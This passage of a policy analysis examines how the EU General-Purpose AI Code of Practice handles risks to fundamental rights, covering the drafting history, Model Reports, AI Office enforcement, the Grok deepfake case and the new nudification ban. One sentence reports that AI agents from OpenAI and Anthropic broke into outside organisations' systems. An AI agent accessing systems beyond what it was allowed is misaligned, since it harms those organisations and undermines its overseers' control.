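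Their answer to the problem of units is to rank severity rather than price it. Courts already rank interferences when they decide which of two rights prevails in a case. EU judges have even put a figure on one breach, ordering the Commission to pay a person €400 for unlawfully transferring their data to a non-EU country. Gasiola and colleagues favour a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor considers how serious the interference would be before considering how likely it is. This way, a very grave harm is not overlooked because its severity was multiplied by a low probability.

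The approach was proposed for AI systems that the Act sorts into risk levels, but the same definition of risk applies to general-purpose models. It suits sexualised fakes, where each case is grave. In hiring, it could mislead an assessor who looked at one rejection at a time, because a single missed interview may seem minor and much of the harm comes from the number of people affected.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo et al., 2025) proposes a qualitative method instead. The assessor works through "what-if" scenarios, from general ones, such as AI in law enforcement, to specific ones, such as facial recognition. For each scenario, the assessor identifies the legal duties and rights at stake and settles conflicts between rights by testing whether an interference is proportionate. The assessor can revise the conclusions when new facts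 or arguments appear.

This method would help a provider whose privacy filter also blocks lawful speech, because the provider must decide which right should give way. It is less helpful for deciding how large a gap in shortlisting is too large. Ferrigno and colleagues also acknowledge that models with systemic risk require examining more scenarios than high-risk systems do, which could make the method very laborious.

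The objection is weaker against the Code than against a purely numerical method, since Measure 3.4 accepts qualitative estimates. A provider can also measure how often a model treats people unequally without putting a value on equality. The ratio of 0.89 in the example describes the model's behaviour, but whether it is acceptable is a moral and legal judgement, and the objection is right that the provider cannot derive that judgement from a formula.

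### Mitigation and the Model Report

If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has made the risk acceptable. It can add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. It must then identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable.

Many of the safeguards suggested in Measure 5.1 suit deliberate misuse best. A provider can filter requests for sexualised images of real people or train the model to refuse them. Training a model to refuse to rank CVs would prevent biased rankings, but it would also block a legitimate use. Removing names from CVs may not be enough to prevent bias, because schools, languages and addresses can also reveal a person's origin. Another suggestion, offering tools to other companies in the value chain, seems more promising for reducing bias, since a recruitment firm could use a ready-made test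 to check its own software.

The signatory explains its decision in the Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify accepting the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the hiring case, one such condition might be that employers start using the model without human review. The signatory must also supply its risk estimates, all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five CVs would be too few to reveal a gap of five percentage points, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

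Signatories must keep the report current. A serious incident or a material change in how people use the model can require an update, and signatories normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

### If the provider finds no systemic risk to rights

A signatory that finds no systemic risk to rights beyond the four specified risks must still describe in the Model Report how it looked for risks of all five types, including risks to fundamental rights. This gives the AI Office a starting point for questions. But while Measure 7.3 requires this description and a justification for the risks the signatory found, it does not expressly require reasons for each risk it rejected, so a brief account might satisfy the wording. The signatory must also keep track of its key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request.

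If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the normal deadline, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding but need not describe how the signatory identified risks, so that description can be left for the full report.

Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report must list the topics on which the provider intends the model to refuse instructions. It must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. This information is useful for freedom of expression whatever the provider has concluded, because the AI Office can use it to check the official policy on political questions. However, a list of refusals would not reveal a model that answers everything with the same slant.

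Signatories must also report serious incidents regardless of what they concluded earlier about the risk. Under Measure 9.3, if a model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, the signatory must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning of that involvement. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and social media, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. These searches and reports may well reveal a leaked medical file, but bias in hiring is harder to detect because it shows up only when someone compares many decisions.

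The public sees much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary has to outline the assessment results and the safeguards, but it does not have to explain how the signatory identified risks. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a signatory examined discrimination and dismissed it or never examined it.

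### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code. The four categories of systemic risk that it "currently addresses" are the four that the Code specifies, which do not include discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression.

OpenAI's working definition helps explain the result. It covers risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. These are only examples, but 50,000 people missing from shortlists at many different employers would not resemble either of them.

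Harmful manipulation is the specified risk most closely tied to rights, but it is the least developed part of the document. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for every specified risk, but OpenAI sets them out only for the other three. The unpublished Framework may contain more.

Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, "and other regulatory requirements". SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks. In explaining its decision to sign the Code, Anthropic also emphasised catastrophic risks, particularly those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrote that the Code's frameworks build on its own earlier safety policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists versions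 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies from April and May 2025, before the Code existed. This history may partly explain the pattern, since companies that adapt such policies to the Code start with catastrophic risks and would have to add risks to fundamental rights.

Both companies already test for bias. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of five large developers and found BBQ in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not at Google, Meta or Microsoft. A company can publish a bias score without deciding what score would stop a release. If it identified the risk as systemic, it would have to make that decision. The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI or xAI treat rights in their own assessments.

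### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can fine a company that leaves repeated requests unanswered, evaluate models itself and demand specific measures. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

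Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety requests covered protecting models against theft, giving external evaluators access, responding to outside safety recommendations and monitoring how people use models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression, though the questions about monitoring could cover harm to any of them.

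Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes later requests to both companies, made after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in the summer. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the resulting changes to risk assessment and security. The reported topics do not include fundamental rights either.

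It makes sense for a new enforcement body to begin with break-ins that have already happened, but a company's conclusion that its model poses no systemic risk to rights is unlikely to cause an incident that forces the AI Office to examine it. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which three organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their models. The letter's examples were computing power and evaluation results, but a declaration that bias is not a systemic risk needs checking just as much.

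Outsiders can also prompt an inquiry. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A recruitment firm that finds its own software treats majority and minority names differently could use that channel to report the underlying model.

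## The dispute over leaving the choice to providers and to other laws

The first two drafts of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. The drafters removed it in March 2025. They argued that other laws were better suited to protecting rights, an argument that events in 2026 have tested.

### Discrimination and privacy in the drafts

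In November 2024, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Four resemble the four in the final Code, and the other two were the use of models to automate AI research and large-scale illegal discrimination. Other risks to rights had weaker wording. Signatories "may identify" further systemic risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements. The drafters had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and asked for comments.

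A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) cut the list to five by moving automated AI research under loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination and described it more fully, with examples such as the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model passing discriminatory patterns on to many products. It excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression. Signatories also had to consider privacy infringements, surveillance and intimate images when looking for additional systemic risks.

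The third draft, from March 2025, had only the four risks now in Appendix 1.4. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reported that discrimination had moved to a second list, along with freedom of expression, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy and most other rights |
|---|---|---|
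| November 2024 | Systemic for every signatory | Signatories may identify them as systemic |
| December 2024 | Systemic for every signatory | Signatories must consider them |
| March 2025 | On the optional list | On the optional list |
| July 2025 (final) | Signatories must consider it | Signatories must consider them |

Discrimination was the main risk dropped from the mandatory list between the first draft and the final text, since privacy was never on it. The specificity test alone does not easily explain this change. In the second draft, the drafters named the considerations behind their selection, the first being that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, and they still selected discrimination. They may later have given that consideration more weight, but the definition in the Act had not changed in the meantime.

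### What the third draft made optional

According to CDT, the drafters still told providers in the third draft to consider the risks on the second list where they were reasonably foreseeable. Providers were to select such a risk for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Critics often called this assessment of rights voluntary, which was a slight overstatement. But the appendix listed these risks only "for potential consideration", and a provider that selected none had little to explain.

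The third draft also made risk tiers optional for everything outside the four selected risks. The second draft had required providers to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk they identified, including discrimination. Under the third, a provider could identify discrimination as a systemic risk without defining a tier at which it would be unacceptable.

The final text reversed part of this. It requires signatories to consider each of the five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and to set acceptance criteria for every risk they find to be systemic. But it does not put discrimination back among the risks that every signatory assesses in full.

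### The case for a short list

The drafters wrote in a note on the third draft, which CDT quotes, that the risks on the second list were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA regulates online platforms, and the DMA limits the market power of the largest ones.

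There is a good practical argument for this. A company that develops a language model does not know which employer will use it, for which jobs, or whether a recruiter will read the applications it rejects. The recruitment firm knows all of this and can test its own software on realistic CVs. If both companies have to assess the same harm, they may duplicate work, or each may assume that the other has done it.

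The other arguments concern cost and speed. The drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Those frameworks deal mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a short list of risks requires little extra work from those companies. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a March 2025 civil society workshop spoke of reducing the requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

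### The critics' reply

Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen in late March 2025. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the work in the European Parliament, Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, and politicians from several party groups. They stressed that lawmakers had never intended to make the assessment of risks to rights voluntary. In their view, the Code's drafters had confused the question of which models are powerful or widespread enough to fall under the rules with the question of which risks providers must assess. They argued that high-impact capabilities help determine which models are covered, but that the risks providers must assess include those to fundamental rights.

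The letter is good evidence of what some of the lawmakers wanted, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the Act because it does not address the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk. EU courts interpret a law by its text, context and purpose, and give little weight to what negotiators say about it a year later.

The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Avaaz Foundation and others (2025) supported the negotiators in their own letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, and responded to the drafters' practical arguments. They found that only one of the industry frameworks the drafters had cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, so building on those frameworks meant adopting their gaps. They also argued that a provider must assess systemic risks even if other companies have duties concerning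 the same harm. This argument is strong because Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law covers.

Only the provider can do some of the work. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a public collection of images for training AI models. Outsiders found child sexual abuse material in it because they could search it. Most training data is closed, so usually only the developer can find and remove such images. Similarly, a recruitment firm that uses a model can measure bias in its behaviour but cannot inspect or change its training data.

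CDT also cited Article 41 of the Act, which lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if a harmonised standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it perplexing that such a gap could be a reason to override a standard but not to reject a code of practice. It warned that external assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so they would have no duty to report any the provider had missed.

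The final text did not end the dispute, and Hacker and colleagues argued in 2026 for a more open rule.

### Testing the argument law by law

The AI Act's rules on AI systems apply to the companies that make or use a product, such as recruitment software. CDT points out that a product can contain a model with systemic risk without being high-risk itself. A chatbot that people consult about politics must normally disclose that it is an AI, but its maker has no general duty to check whether its answers are slanted.

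Recruitment software is high-risk, so Article 9 requires its maker to manage risks to fundamental rights. That duty covers only risks the maker can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. CDT concludes that the duty will not cover risks that come from the underlying model. This goes somewhat too far, because the maker can compare several models and reject the most biased one. But it cannot retrain a model it does not control, and choosing between models will not help much if they all share a bias.

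Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks applicants with AI does not have to do this assessment.

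The GDPR is the most relevant of the other laws for privacy because it can bind a model's developer directly. A company that trains a model on personal data needs a lawful basis, must limit the data to what is necessary, and may have to assess the impact on people's rights. How the GDPR applies after training is less clear. As CDT explains, the European data protection authorities decided in 2024 that whether a finished model is anonymous depends on the case. If it is, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. The authorities listed ways to reduce the risk of leaks but let companies choose among them, and CDT wanted the Code to turn that list into common practice. The GDPR offers little protection against a model that suppresses lawful speech.

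The Digital Services Act comes closest to what the critics wanted from the Code. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, whether or not those risks are specific to advanced technology. A model's developer has this duty only if it also runs such a service and uses the model there.

**The DMA** does almost nothing to address these risks. It applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only to their core services, such as app stores. CDT found no requirement in it to assess risks to fundamental rights.

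The drafters' list does not include EU equality law, although that law forbids employers from discriminating, whatever software they use. But enforcement depends largely on people bringing complaints, and rejected applicants seldom learn how the software ranked them.

Together, these laws cover much of what companies do with a model, and the GDPR covers part of its training. None of them requires the developer to find out how biased or politically slanted a general-purpose model is before other companies build on it.

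### The postponed rules

When the drafters pointed to the rules on high-risk systems, most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026, the same month the AI Office gained its powers over model providers. Together, the rules and those powers would have covered both ends of the value chain. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, gave them different start dates.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The postponed duties include the impact assessments under Article 27. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, and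 links the delay to the need for standards and support.

The delay considerably weakens the drafters' argument on hiring discrimination, because that argument relies on other laws to address the risk. Until December 2027, the maker of recruitment software has no duty under the Act to manage the risk, while the provider of the model can conclude that the risk is not systemic. The drafters could not have foreseen the delay.

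According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This will make it easier for companies to test for discrimination lawfully.

### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of women and children within days. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more and cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

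On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X may also have had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before it introduced Grok's features. The DSA applied to Grok because X is a designated very large platform and, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), had been using the chatbot in various ways since 2024.

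The announcement refers only to the DSA, although xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter six months earlier. As a signatory, xAI had to consider intimate images when it looked for systemic risks in any model the chapter covered, but the AI Office could not yet enforce that duty. Even after a careful assessment, xAI might have found no systemic risk, because less advanced image models could already produce fake intimate images.

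Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that builds a model into its service is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. The corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This avoids assessing the same harm twice, but it relies on the platform to assess that harm under the DSA.

X apparently did not assess the risks from Grok. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that, because the two services are linked, Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the presumption in recital 118 still held, xAI could rely on an assessment that nobody had carried out. That would defeat the presumption's purpose,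 and a recital cannot override Article 55 in any case.

The presumption also covers only models inside a platform. xAI announced restrictions on image generation in January, but Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reported in June that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok.com. The Commission's case concerns Grok's functions on X. For a separate website like Grok.com, the duties of the model's provider matter much more, and the Code could have made a difference there.

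### What the DSA adds

The Grok case shows that a company can neglect a risk even when the law requires an assessment. X decided what to include in its reports, much as a signatory of the Code decides which risks are systemic. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission similarly faulted Meta for not properly assessing the severity and probability of scam advertising, a risk that had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports.

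Outsiders can check platforms' assessments, because platforms must publish them and independent auditors examine them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand, but they were able to build a searchable public library of them. Vergnolle was able to read X's assessment and establish that it left out Grok. Nobody outside xAI and the AI Office can check xAI's Model Reports in this way unless the company publishes enough of them.

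Publication has not brought a quick result. Ten months after the Commission opened its investigation, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

### The ban on sexualised fakes

Lawmakers responded to the fakes with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The new point (ba) of Article 5(1), quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material. A provider can avoid the ban through adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

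For these images, companies must now act whether or not the risk is systemic. The ban applies to companies of any size, and to old models as well as advanced ones. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Victims can also go directly to court. But the ban applies to AI systems, so it does not directly target a company that only licenses an image model to others. Such a company must still decide under the Code whether the model poses a systemic risk.

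Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. That criticism is fair for Grok on X, since the DSA already applied. It is less convincing for the many small websites that exist only to digitally undress people, because the DSA's duty to assess systemic risks does not apply to them. The Commission has addressed these sites indirectly by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop such tools from spreading. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU.
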